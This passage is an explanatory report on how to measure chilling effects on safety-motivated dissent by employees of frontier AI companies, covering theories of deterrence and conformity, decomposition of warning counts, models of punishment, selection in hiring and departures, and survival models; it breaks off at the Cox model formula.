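# Measuring Chilling Effects on Safety-Motivated Action Inside Frontier AI Companies

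## What counts as a chilling effect inside an AI company

A chilling effect occurs when fear of a penalty stops people from doing something legitimate. American judges and legal scholars developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s to describe laws that deterred people from lawful speech. Employers, including frontier AI companies, can have the same effect on their staff. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models.

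Imagine an engineer at one of these companies who is helping to prepare a new model for release. The company's safety policy calls for two weeks of testing for dangerous capabilities. The launch date moves forward, and the team finishes the tests in three days. The engineer notices and says nothing. Her silence could have many explanations:

- She thinks three days were enough.
- She had doubts, but her more experienced colleagues seemed calm, and she concluded that the test must be fine.
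- She assumes that somebody else has raised it, or that it is another team's job.
- She expects that nobody would move the launch date whatever she said. This is futility, the belief that speaking up would change nothing, and it produces silence without fear.
- She objected to an earlier launch, lost her place in the planning meetings, and does not want to go through that again.
- Nothing bad has ever happened to her at work, but she expects that it would if she spoke.

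A penalty is a cost that someone imposes on a person because she acted, such as dismissal, lost shares, a stalled career or losing a place in meetings. Anticipatory self-censorship is holding back because one expects a penalty, whether or not it would come. The chilling effect includes silence that comes from fear of a penalty, but not silence that comes from agreement, misplaced trust or a belief that objecting is futile. It also excludes selection on beliefs, which is a change in how many staff hold a worry because of who applies, gets hired, stays and leaves. If the company employs few people who would worry about a three-day test, few will object, even if nobody is afraid. An outsider sees the same silence in every case, so counting objections cannot show the cause.

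The definition also depends on a comparison between what people do and what they would do without the fear. An engineer who would have kept quiet anyway has not been chilled, even if her employer is harsh. A company with plenty of open dissent may still have a large chilling effect if its staff would otherwise dissent much more.

### Calculation and conformity

The classic account is legal scholar Frederick Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), which starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. Someone whose plans are lawful still risks a court ruling against her, as well as the cost of defending herself. A rule against unlawful conduct therefore also discourages lawful conduct near the legal limit, and it discourages more of it when that limit is vague. The US Supreme Court had described this pattern in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), reasoning that under a broad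 libel law, critics of officials would hold back even true statements because they might fail to prove them.

Schauer treated the chilling effect as a branch of decision theory, and his reasoning also applies to the engineer. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance of a penalty and *C* the loss it would cause her. Let *q* be the chance that speaking up changes the outcome and *B* the value she puts on that change. If she weighs these against each other, she speaks when *qB* is greater than *pC*. Suppose, for illustration, that she has $2 million to lose and sees a 2% chance of losing it. Then *pC* is $40,000, a large expected loss for asking a question, even though she thinks a penalty very unlikely. Futility is a different problem, in which *q* is close to zero and she stays silent even if *p* is zero.

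Schauer was writing about chilling effects caused by the state, and American constitutional law still uses the term that way. Youn (2013) defines a First Amendment chilling effect as an indirect result of governmental action. A private employer is not a government, so inside a company the term describes how people behave and does not by itself give them a legal claim. The feared consequences are also broader. Calvert (2025), in *Fear of Speaking Out Online*, lists job loss and social ostracism alongside legal sanctions as things that may chill speech.

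The legal scholar Jonathon Penney thinks Schauer got the psychology wrong. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) argues that people often do not know the law and seldom make this kind of calculation, and it cites research that found the effects of deterrence "modest to negligible". In Penney's account, people who are unsure what to do look at what others do and conform. He draws on an experiment from the 1930s in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put volunteers in a dark room and asked how far a stationary point of light had moved. Volunteers who judged alone gave varying answers, but when they answered aloud in groups of three, they converged on a shared figure and kept to it when they later judged alone.

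Sherif's volunteers copied one another even though they had no punishment to fear. Penney distinguishes copying others to get things right from copying them to avoid disapproval, and his theory of chilling effects covers both. An engineer who stops worrying about a test because she takes her colleagues' calm as evidence has changed her mind. If she still doubts the test but dreads being seen as difficult and left out of meetings, she fears a penalty. A study of fear should count her only in the second case, but the two cases look the same from outside.

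The two accounts suggest different remedies for a workplace. If Schauer is right, employees should stay silent more often when penalties are larger and rules are vaguer, and less often when the company spells out what they may disclose or when they have less to lose. Penney's theory suggests that a clearer rule would do little in a team where nobody objects, and that one respected researcher objecting in an open meeting might do more. It also implies that conformity changes what people say as well as how much they say. Some staff may express worries they do not hold if leaders talk constantly about safety, and others will play down their worries if leaders mock such concerns.

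In a later book, which opens with *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney lists four things that strengthen a chilling effect: observation, uncertainty, personal threats, and power and authority. An employer that can read its staff's messages and sets their pay already has at least two of these.

The evidence for his theory is suggestive when it comes to employees, and no more. In one of Penney's surveys, internet users reacted least to a general law about online speech, more to monitoring, and most to a legal threat addressed to them personally. He fitted a curve to the results and proposes it as a way to predict chilling effects elsewhere. But a quadratic curve can pass through any three points, so the order of the three scenarios is informative and the shape of the curve is not. The respondents were also reacting to scenarios about their online activity, with no job at stake. (His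 study of Wikipedia use measured real behaviour, though again not that of employees.)

The disagreement probably matters less inside a company. Much of the research Penney cites against deterrence concerns criminal law, where offenders may not know the statute and punishment is uncertain. An engineer, by contrast, knows her manager and could face consequences within weeks. Penney himself expects deterrence to work better when punishment is personal, swift and likely.

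Past whistleblowers seem to have felt several pressures at once. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report each weighed against reporting in between 40% and 80% of the cases. Everyone in the sample eventually reported, so we can infer little from these figures about how many other people the same obstacles stopped.

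### The ladder of actions

A safety-motivated action is anything an employee does because of a worry about AI risk. Such actions range from a private question to one colleague to a resignation covered in the press.

| Action | What the engineer might do | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Private question | Ask a teammate whether three days were enough | One colleague |
| Internal objection | Write to her manager, or speak up in the launch meeting | Her team and its managers |
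| Refusal | Decline to sign off the test | Her team and its managers, who must now find someone else |
| Escalation | Go to the board or an internal reporting channel | Directors or compliance staff |
| Outside report | Contact a regulator or an outside evaluator | Officials or evaluators, perhaps in confidence |
| Public criticism | Publish her concerns or sign an open letter | Anyone, though she may withhold her name |
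| Public resignation | Leave and say why | Anyone, including future employers |

The order is not strict. Refusing to sign off a test may cost her more than a confidential call to a regulator.

People often escalate in stages. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the first reports and more than 80% of the last ones went to someone outside the organisation. Fear can stop people from escalating without silencing them. In another illustrative example, 100 employees are worried. Without fear, 50 would ask a private question and go no further, 30 would object in writing, 15 would go to the board and 5 would speak publicly. With fear, the figures become 80, 15, 4 and 1. The number who go beyond a private question falls from 50 to 20, but a survey that measured only whether employees had ever raised a concern would find no chilling effect, because all 100 still do something.

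That loss matters because a private question leaves no record and nobody has to answer it. Fear can also change how people discuss a concern without ending the discussion. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), which considers how outside reviewers might check whether companies follow their own safety policies, warns that staff might censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record. A reviewer who then read the company's messages would find less disagreement than there was.

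Fear may sometimes lead people to escalate rather than stay silent. An employee who distrusts her managers may skip the internal objection and go straight to a journalist. And a company that handles problems well when employees first ask about them privately will see few public resignations. A low count of public actions is therefore evidence of a chilling effect only to the extent that fear explains it.

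### Confidentiality and where it ends

Companies rightly want to deter some disclosures. The clearest case is a model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. A thief with a copy could use the model without the company's safeguards, and the company could never get the copy back. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls weights high-value assets and says developers should secure them against theft from both inside and outside the company.

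Trade secrets such as training methods can lose their value as soon as a rival learns them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for reporting dangerous AI capabilities to government, found that companies worry that even the government's security might be too weak to prevent leaks. Some safety findings are hazardous, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build it. Leaks can also cause a chilling effect, because staff who expect every draft to reach the press will write fewer frank ones.

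Schauer distinguished benign deterrence, which stops what a rule properly forbids, from the chilling of conduct that deserves protection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a workable way to draw that line for AI companies: protected whistleblowing could include high-level descriptions of possible violations and pointers for investigators, but exclude the digital transfer of models, data or code outside secure systems. By that standard, the engineer may tell a regulator that her team spent three days on a two-week test, but may not send the regulator the model. Some cases are harder to classify, such as when her only proof is an internal log full of technical detail.

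Confidentiality has a chilling effect when it deters people from actions it has no good reason to restrict. Most employees could not say exactly where their non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids revealing confidential information, stops applying. Schauer's reasoning about statutes also applies to these contracts. The vaguer the wording, the more permitted actions people avoid to be safe. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that trade secrecy may obstruct disclosure about AI systems, and suggests whistleblowing as one response. Protecting a company's reputation is a weaker reason for secrecy than protecting security, because the public may need to know the information that embarrasses the company.

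An internal channel can serve both sides because it lets a concern be heard without confidential information leaving the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' written safety policies, gave Microsoft 75% for its "speak-up culture", quoting a promise that staff can report concerns anonymously and with protection from retaliation. The promise is useful, but it doesn't show whether a frightened employee would believe it.

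### What is unusual about these workplaces

Few people can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was good enough, and those who can often work in small teams. The whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study mostly came from large organisations, with a median of about 38,000 employees. Google and Meta are also large, but the group that ran a particular test is much smaller. If only six people knew that a test took three days, an anonymous complaint about it would give the person who made it little protection.

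Pay adds to the pressure. Technology companies commonly grant staff shares, or rights to shares, that vest (become theirs) in stages. Suppose the engineer receives shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years. After 18 months she owns $1.5 million of them, and if she leaves for any reason she forfeits the other $2.5 million. If the company dismissed her for speaking up, that loss would be a penalty. She would lose the same amount by resigning in protest, so unvested shares discourage protest resignations even at a company that treats its critics well. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, asserts that fear of losing equity keeps employees from warning the government, but it does not measure how many are deterred. It also proposes that companies promise not to retaliate against risk-related criticism by interfering with benefits that have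 already vested.

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an engineer with a reputation for making trouble has few comparable employers to move to. But rare skills also give people bargaining power, and a rival may be glad to hire a researcher who left over safety. Which effect is stronger depends on how rivals treat such applicants.

Finally, much of what worries these employees is legal. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. That may be clearly risky but break no law, and many whistleblower laws protect only people who report lawbreaking. The engineer with the three-day test is in this position, so she would have to decide for herself whether what she saw was serious enough to report, with no statute to cite if her employer disagreed.

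## Why counting warnings cannot show what causes silence

Suppose that 20 employees of an AI company give a warning in one year, and that an outsider somehow learns of all 20. The count depends on how many of the staff are worried and on how many of the worried people act. If nobody gives more than one warning, then

warnings = *N* × *h* × *a*

where *N* is the number of staff, *h* is the share who hold a worry and *a* is the share of those worried people who act on it.

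In an illustrative example, two companies have 1,000 staff each. At company A, 10% of staff are worried and 20% of them act. At company B, 40% are worried and 5% of them act. Each company produces 20 warnings, but 80 worried people keep quiet at A and 380 do at B. Company A has few warnings mainly because few of its staff are worried. Company B has many worried staff, but something stops nearly all of them from acting.

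Real tallies have the same limitation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has documented 6 cases from named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from inside frontier AI and big technology companies. Its accounts describe the concerns these insiders raised and the harm they suffered for raising them. But nobody knows how many of their colleagues had similar concerns, so nobody can calculate the rate of speaking up from these 22 cases and reports.

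A high count of warnings may even be a good sign. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that more internal reports do not necessarily mean a firm has more problems, and may mean that managers are trying to deal with problems early. Their data came from NAVEX Global, which supplies reporting systems to over half of the Fortune 500 (Ethical Systems, *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*). Firms whose staff used these systems more actively faced fewer lawsuits. Good management may explain both the reports and the fewer lawsuits, but the finding is enough reason not to treat a low count as good news.

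### What makes a worried person act

Schauer's reasoning sets *qB*, the expected good of speaking up, against *pC*, the expected penalty. Speaking up also has costs that nobody imposes as a punishment. The engineer has to spend evenings documenting the problem, and she may feel disloyal to a team she likes. If *K* stands for these other costs, she acts when

*qB* > *pC* + *K*

If *pC* is $40,000, as in the earlier illustration, *K* is worth $10,000 to her and a delayed launch is worth $1 million, she will speak if she thinks her chance of delaying the launch is above 5%. Without the fear, she would speak at anything above 1%. Fear therefore silences her only if she puts her chances between 1% and 5%. Below 1% she would stay quiet even without the fear, and above 5% she speaks despite it.

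Let *a*₀ be the share of the same worried staff who would act if they were not afraid. The chilling effect is then *N* × *h* × (*a*₀ − *a*) warnings. If *a*₀ at company B is 30%, the company would have 120 warnings without fear, and the chilling effect is 100. If most of B's worried staff think that warnings are pointless, *a*₀ might be only 6%, and the chilling effect is 4. A researcher who knew exactly how many people were worried and how many acted still could not tell which figure is right, because *a*₀ describes a situation that did not happen.

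"The same staff" means that everything else about them stays the same, including their worries, their loyalties and their views on whether management listens. In a real workplace, removing fear would change these too. If fear vanished across a whole company, people would hear colleagues objecting, and some would conclude that objecting works. Others might leave objecting to those who had already spoken. An experiment that protects a handful of employees could therefore produce different results from one that protects everyone.

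Dahl and Knepper (2022) test a similar model in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* In their model, a worker who reports harassment may end it and win compensation, and she is more likely to win if the harassment is severe. But her employer may fire her, which would hurt her more when jobs are scarce or unemployment benefits are low. She therefore reports only harassment above some level of severity, and that level is higher under those conditions. Milder cases then go unreported, so the remaining complaints should be stronger on average.

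In 2013 North Carolina cut its maximum unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 a week and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20. Dahl and Knepper studied harassment charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. They counted a charge as having merit if it ended in a settlement, in benefits for the worker or in a finding of reasonable cause. After the cut, the share of charges with merit rose by 7 percentage points, or more than 30%, relative to other Southern states.

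The test works because the cut in unemployment benefit made losing a job more costly, raising *C*, without any obvious effect on *q*, the chance that a complaint would succeed. Futility is therefore a poor explanation for the result. A study of AI companies would need another event that raises *C* without affecting *q*. Unemployment benefit hardly matters to an engineer with millions of dollars in unvested shares, but a change in the rules on what she forfeits when she leaves might work.

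The number of charges would have been a much worse guide. Dahl and Knepper point out that employers may behave worse when they expect fewer complaints, so the count can rise or fall as silence spreads. They compared charges with Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace", which people make in private. Each one-point rise in the national unemployment rate went with a rise of 1.22 points in the search index and only 0.13 points in charges. This gap fits the theory, though searches are a rough proxy because people also look up the phrase for training courses. At an AI company, managers who expect no objections might shorten safety tests more often, and the outsider could keep counting 20 warnings a year while both the problems and the silence grew.

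### Splitting a fall in warnings

Comparing one company with itself over time avoids some differences between workplaces, but the share of staff who are worried and the share of worried staff who act can still both change. In another illustrative company of 1,000 people, 40% of staff are worried in year one and 20% of those worried act, which gives 80 warnings. In year two, 25% are worried and 8% of those act, which gives 20 warnings. We want to know how much of the fall of 60 comes from having fewer worried staff and how much from worried staff acting less often.

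Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for this kind of problem in 1955. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula and its history. Demographers wanted to know, for example, how far two places differed in their death rates because one had an older population, and how far because people of the same age died at different rates. Kitagawa's answer was to multiply the difference in each factor by the average of the other. With worry in place of age, this gives:

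- Composition: 1,000 × (0.40 − 0.25) × (0.20 + 0.08)/2 = 21 warnings
- Behaviour: 1,000 × (0.20 − 0.08) × (0.40 + 0.25)/2 = 39 warnings

Staff with no worry do not appear in the sum because they give no safety-motivated warnings in either year.

The split of 21 and 39 is a reasonable summary, but it isn't exact, because it relies on the convention of averaging the results from two possible orders of change. If the number of worried staff fell first, while 20% of them still acted, composition would account for 30 of the lost warnings and behaviour for the other 30. If behaviour changed first, composition would account for 12 and behaviour for 48. Kitagawa also had a version that reports the overlap as a separate term.

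The method needs only the proportions, so researchers can use it when privacy prevents them from sharing individual records, as Oaxaca and Sierminska note. An AI company could publish two percentages a year without identifying anyone, but someone would first have to get honest answers from its staff.

Fear is only one possible cause of the 39, so it would be a mistake to call it a chilling effect. Worried staff may have acted less often because they became afraid, which raises *pC*. They may have watched managers ignore several warnings and given up, which lowers *q*. They may have grown more loyal to a team under pressure from a rival, which raises *K*. Or managers may have persuaded them that the problem was under control, so that they still worried but saw less value in a warning, which lowers *B*. The 21 also has more than one possible cause. Some people may have stopped worrying altogether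 without anyone joining or leaving, which would count as composition even though it is not selection on beliefs.

The way a survey measures worry can also change how many lost warnings Kitagawa's formula attributes to behaviour. Suppose that 200 of the 400 worried people in year one were seriously worried, and 40% of those 200 acted. The other 200 were mildly worried and never acted. During the year, 150 of the seriously worried people leave, and the company replaces them with people who have no worries. It now has 250 worried staff, of whom 50 are seriously worried. 40% of those 50 still act, so warnings fall from 80 to 20. Nobody's behaviour has changed, but the formula attributes 39 of the 60 lost warnings to behaviour because the survey put serious and mild worry in one category.

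Suppose instead that nobody left and all 400 people are still worried, but 150 of them are too frightened to admit it in the survey. The true share of worried people who act is 5%, and the whole fall of 60 comes from behaviour. But the survey records those 150 as unworried, so the published percentages are the same as in the first case, and the formula still attributes 21 of the 60 to composition.

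### Why an effective threat leaves few victims

Dismissals and demotions can be recorded, but counting them can also mislead, because the count falls when fewer people give warnings. Suppose the same illustrative company punishes one in ten of the people who give warnings, which is 8 of 80 in year one and 2 of 20 in year two. Anyone who counted only the cases would think the company had become gentler. If fear caused the fall in warnings, the threat of punishment had become more effective, and a threat that silenced everyone would leave no cases to count.

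Dahl and Knepper report, for example, that the number of harassment charges filed each year in the United States fell by 37% between 2000 and 2015, while the share alleging retaliation rose from 52% to 72%. These figures imply that charges alleging retaliation fell by about 13%. Someone who tracked only the number of retaliation charges would have seen an improvement, even though people who filed had become more likely to say their employer had retaliated against them.

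Dividing penalties by warnings helps, but the rate can also mislead. Suppose 40 of the 80 people who gave warnings in year one were easy to replace, and the company punished 8 of them and no one else. If all 40 then stop giving warnings, the penalty rate drops from 10% to zero because everyone still giving warnings is hard to replace.

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models the general case. An authority, which could be a government or a corporation, decides how much dissent to tolerate, how closely to watch the population and how severely to punish. Each person in the population has a level of dissent they would like to express and a degree of boldness, meaning how much they care about expressing it compared with avoiding punishment.

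In the simplest case, the authority tolerates no dissent, sees all of it and gives every offender the same punishment. A person then speaks only if her boldness multiplied by her desired dissent is greater than the severity of the punishment. Someone with a boldness of 2 and a desired dissent of 0.5 would keep quiet once the severity passed 1. If the authority sets the severity above the highest such product in the population, everybody keeps quiet and it never has to punish anyone, provided that everyone believes the threat.

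Few authorities could impose such a policy overnight, so Daymude and colleagues also simulated one that starts with moderate rules and adjusts them by trial and error, facing 100,000 people. In the run they describe in detail, it first drifted towards allowing all dissent. It then tightened its rules step by step, and punishments spiked while the boldest people still held out. Once those people gave in, punishments fell away again. A low number of penalties is therefore what one would expect both from a tolerant authority and from one that has suppressed nearly all dissent. (When the simulated population was bold enough, the authority usually settled on tolerance.)

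The model also gives a reason to expect some people to soften their objections rather than drop them. If the punishment grows with the offence and the authority does not see everything, people with moderate grievances say what they think, while those with the strongest grievances understate them. For example, an engineer who wants to go to the board might instead ask a teammate a private question.

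People in the model value speaking for its own sake, so they never stay silent because speaking would be futile, and they cannot resign. These two features limit what we can learn about a company from the model. The threat causes all the self-censorship in the model because the model contains no other cause.

Researchers who study the US Congress have faced the same problem. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran challenged the view that federal agencies were beyond congressional control, which rested partly on how rarely Congress held hearings or investigations. They argued that the more effective the "club behind the door" is, the less often Congress has to use it. Rare sanctions are therefore consistent with both congressional control and agency independence.

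Weingast and Moran therefore looked for different evidence. They checked whether the Federal Trade Commission's choice of cases followed the political views of the senators who oversaw it, and in data from 1964 to 1976 it did. One could run a similar test at an AI company by checking whether the subjects that staff raise change when the leaders' known preferences change. But Weingast and Moran list influence over appointments among the tools of Congress, so an agency might follow the senators' views because of who ran it, with no threat involved. The company test would have a similar weakness, because selection could produce the same change without a threat.

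People who speak despite a threat probably also differ from those who stay quiet. Ritter and Conrad make this argument about protest in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*. When people expect a government crackdown, many stay home, so an observer sees neither protest nor crackdown. Those who protest anyway are unusually determined, and the government may respond to them differently than it would have to those who stayed home.

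To get round this, Ritter and Conrad used rainfall as a source of chance variation in protest, reasoning that rain keeps protesters at home but does not change police orders. They found that protest led to repression in African democracies and US states, but found no clear effect in African non-democracies, where they expected governments to have deterred most protest beforehand. Ritter and Monroe (2024), a correction to the article, fixed errors in the data and reached the same conclusions. In the corrected results, however, the main rainfall measure is associated with less protest in African non-democracies but slightly more in African democracies and US states, which does not fit the idea that rain keeps people at home. The argument about who turns out is more persuasive than the estimates. In an AI company, that argument implies that the way managers treat a famous researcher who objects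 is weak evidence of how they would treat a junior engineer.

### How the causes feed one another

The examples so far have treated selection, penalties and fear separately, but each can produce the others. For example, a company sidelines an engineer after she objects to a launch. She resigns, and two worried colleagues who saw what happened start looking for other jobs. Applicants who hear the story go elsewhere. A survey a year later would find fewer worried people at the company, and it would be correct to call that change selection, even though a penalty started it.

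Suppose fear caused the entire fall in warnings in year two, because it drove out 150 worried people and made those who stayed less willing to act. If the fear disappeared today, the 250 worried people still there would act at the old rate of 20% and give 50 warnings instead of 20, so the chilling effect among current staff is 30 warnings. If the fear had never existed, the company would still have 400 worried people and 80 warnings. A study of current staff would miss the other 30 lost warnings, which the people who left would have given.

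Economists who study pay have run into this difficulty. *Causal Pitfalls in the Decomposition of Wage Gaps* (2015) warns that the usual ways of splitting a pay gap into explained and unexplained parts hold constant factors that gender or ethnicity may have affected. If discrimination keeps women out of well-paid jobs, comparing men and women in the same job misses part of the discrimination. Similarly, comparing only the worried people who remain at a company misses any effect fear had on those who left.

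Departures can also make the remaining staff quieter. Each time a worried employee leaves, the others lose a possible ally and an anonymous complaint becomes easier to trace. Those who remain see calm colleagues and may decide, as Penney's theory would suggest, that there is little to worry about. A company that has hired only people who share its leaders' optimism will seldom have reason to punish anyone, so its clean record is weak evidence of how it would treat a critic.

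Separating the causes of silence therefore takes several kinds of evidence, and the order of events matters as much as the totals. The table shows what each cause, including futility, would produce if it acted alone. A protected survey is designed so that nobody can connect an answer with the person who gave it. Statements by former employees need particular care, because the speakers may still own shares in the company or have signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them to criticise it.

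| Evidence | Selection on beliefs | Penalties | Anticipatory self-censorship | Futility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departures | Worried staff leave more often than others, or few join | People leave soon after raising a concern | Worried staff may stay and keep quiet | Worried staff leave after managers ignore concerns |
| Dismissals | No link with having spoken up | More common among those who spoke than among similar staff who did not | Few, because few people speak | No link with having spoken up |
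| Protected surveys | Few staff report a worry | Staff who spoke up report what it cost them | More staff admit to worries than in ordinary surveys, and they give fear as the reason for silence | Many staff report worries, and they say that speaking changes nothing |
| Anonymous signing | Few sign, with or without their names | People who have already paid a cost for speaking withhold their names | Many more sign when they can withhold their names | Anonymity makes little difference |
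| Speech after leaving | Leavers repeat what they said openly inside | Leavers describe specific acts of retaliation | Leavers raise worries that they never raised inside | Leavers speak if they think that outsiders will act |

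## Selection: who joins, who stays and what departure records show

In 1987 the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that an organisation's character comes largely from the people in it. His attraction-selection-attrition model has three steps. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them, employers pick the applicants who seem to suit the organisation, and recruits who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Schneider predicted that as the cycle repeats, the people in an organisation become more alike. None of them has to change for this to happen, unlike in socialisation, where a workplace gradually changes the people who stay. (Schneider used "selection" only for the employer's choice. Selection on beliefs covers all three steps.)

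Psychologists have tested the model mostly on personality. *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) compared about 13,000 managers from 142 organisations across US industry and found that personality differed between organisations by more than chance would explain. But because the study compared managers at only one point in time, it cannot show whether those in the same organisation were already alike when they joined or grew alike later.

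Early tests of the separate steps gave weaker results. In *Do People Make the Place?*, participants had job offers from two organisations, and those who chose one differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement but in no other need the researchers measured. Bretz and Dreher (1990), in *Reframing turnover/personality research in the context of the attraction-selection-attrition hypothesis*, pointed to repeated failures to link personality with homogeneity and urged researchers to work out first what fitting an organisation means. Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones (1998), in *Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process*, had more success with 681 people in five organisations. They found that the link between personality and planning to leave varied with a person's organisation and occupation, as one would expect if people who fit poorly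 want to leave, although many people who plan to leave never do.

Later researchers followed people over time. Temple University's *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?* describes a study in which Oh and other researchers tracked employees of three South Korean companies and found that personalities within a company became less varied. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) used a German survey that followed the same people from 2005 to 2017, and analysed joiners, stayers and leavers separately. People with similar personalities joined similar occupations, people who were unlike others in their occupation were more likely to leave it, and people who stayed in similar occupations grew more alike. Both selection and socialisation therefore contributed to the similarity within occupations.

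Rossetti and colleagues studied occupations, but a researcher can move from one AI company to another without changing occupation. Personality also changes slowly, whereas one alarming test result could quickly change an engineer's mind about AI risk. These differences make the older research a poor guide to how strong selection on beliefs will be in AI companies, though it still gives good reason to look for it. The German design would transfer well, since a company could ask recruits about their worries when they join and again each year, then compare those who stay with those who leave.

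### Who applies, who gets in and who goes

An engineer who thinks a company is building something dangerous may choose not to apply, and the company then has no record of them. Some people encourage that choice. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?* wanted "idealistic talented people" to reconsider investing their careers in such organisations.

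Recruiters can screen out people who worry about AI risk without asking about it, for example by turning down anyone who seems likely to be difficult, or by relying on referrals from staff who recommend people like themselves. Screening can also favour worried applicants. According to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed concern that new recruits are coming for the money rather than the mission. A company that hires for belief in a safety mission may end up with staff who worry a great deal about AI but trust their employer to handle it. Few of them would then see a reason to warn anyone about the company itself, even though a high share of staff would be worried about AI.

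Ishual and Bagiński write in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that many people concerned about existential risk join AI companies to work on safety, even though they think the race between the companies is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban. Their joining could make a company's staff more worried than AI researchers in general.

Determining which way selection runs requires a comparison figure for the people the companies could have hired. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have more priority. Alexander argues that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned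 as those inside. If so, selection has not made company staff much less worried overall. But most respondents were academics, so the survey provides only the outside figure, and companies could still differ widely from one another even if the inside and outside averages were equal.

### How fast a workforce can change

A hypothetical company has 1,000 staff, 40% of whom are worried. Each year, 25% of the worried staff and 10% of the others leave. The company fills every vacancy, and 20% of the replacements are worried.

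| Year | Worried at start | Worried leavers | Other leavers | Worried replacements | Worried at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 60 | 32 | 332 (33.2%) |
| 2 | 332 | 83 | 67 | 30 | 279 (27.9%) |

If 20% of worried staff give a warning each year, warnings fall from 80 to 66 and then to 56, even though nobody has changed their mind or felt any fear. At the same rates, the worried share would fall to 18% after five years and eventually settle at about 9%. That is below the 20% among recruits because worried recruits also leave faster.

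Hiring and departures both reduce the share of worried staff. If worried staff left at the same 10% rate as everyone else, their share after one year would be 38%. If they left at 25% but 40% of the replacements were worried, it would be 36.4%. The combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, because faster departures create more vacancies for people who are less likely to be worried. To cancel the loss, 100 of the 160 replacements, or 62.5%, would have to be worried.

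Hiring can change the share of staff who are worried even if nobody leaves. If the company grew from 1,000 to 2,000 people and 20% of the recruits were worried, the worried share would fall from 40% to 30%. But the number of worried staff would rise from 400 to 600, so warnings should increase. A study that looked only at departures would miss the change in share.

The mix of jobs at a company can also affect the share of staff who report being worried. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found that frontier AI companies now have much the same shares of sales, marketing and design staff as big technology companies. If a company hires hundreds of salespeople, its share of worried staff could fall while its researchers remain just as worried. Comparisons should therefore be between people in the same kind of job.

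### Building a departure dataset

A useful dataset has one row for each period that a person spends on a team. The row records the company, the team, the start and end dates, the person's next employer, any stated reason for leaving and the source of each fact. Three kinds of public record can supply most of this:

- Professional profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, give job titles and approximate dates. People update them late and often omit their team. SignalFire left Meta's AI division out of its 2026 analysis of AI companies because LinkedIn does not list it separately from the rest of Meta.
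- Author lists on papers and model reports show who worked on which subject. They miss people who never publish, and a paper may appear long after its authors did the work. If managers block safety papers, the safety team will seem to shrink even though everyone is still there.
- Announcements and news stories give reasons and more exact dates, but mostly for well-known people. Even these dates need checking. On 3 August 2026 Axios wrote that Google had lost the researchers Noam Shazeer and John Jumper "last month", but Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, had covered the departures on 23 June. An error of that size hardly affects a yearly rate, but it could put a resignation on the wrong side of a disputed product launch.

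The researcher should start with a roster of everyone on the team on a fixed date and find out what happened to each person. A list compiled from news of departures omits the people who stayed, so it can't give a departure rate. Ten departures would be half of a 20-person safety team but only 5% of a 200-person team, and AI companies rarely publish the size of these teams.

Transfers need their own category. A safety researcher who moves to a product team has left the safety team but not the company, and may still do similar work. The recorded reason for leaving is also unreliable, because a company and a dismissed employee may both prefer to call a firing a resignation. Researchers should record the reason as unknown unless they have evidence for it. They can then run the analysis twice, treating the unknown cases first as resignations and then as dismissals, to see whether the result changes.

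Ordinary turnover is the benchmark for interpreting departure records. SignalFire's 2026 report put attrition at about 9% for engineers at large technology companies and about 13% for sales and design staff. If those are yearly rates, a team of 30 engineers would lose two or three people a year even without a dispute over safety.

### Comparing exit rates with a survival model

Survival models, which medical statisticians developed to study how long patients live, also work for studying how long employees stay. For each month of employment, they estimate the chance that someone still at the company will leave that month. They count people who have not left by the end of the study as having stayed at least until the last date on record, because dropping these people would exaggerate turnover and treating them as permanent would understate it.

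The most common version is the Cox model, in which the exit rate after *t* months in the job is

λ(*t*) = λ₀(*t*) × exp(β*s*)

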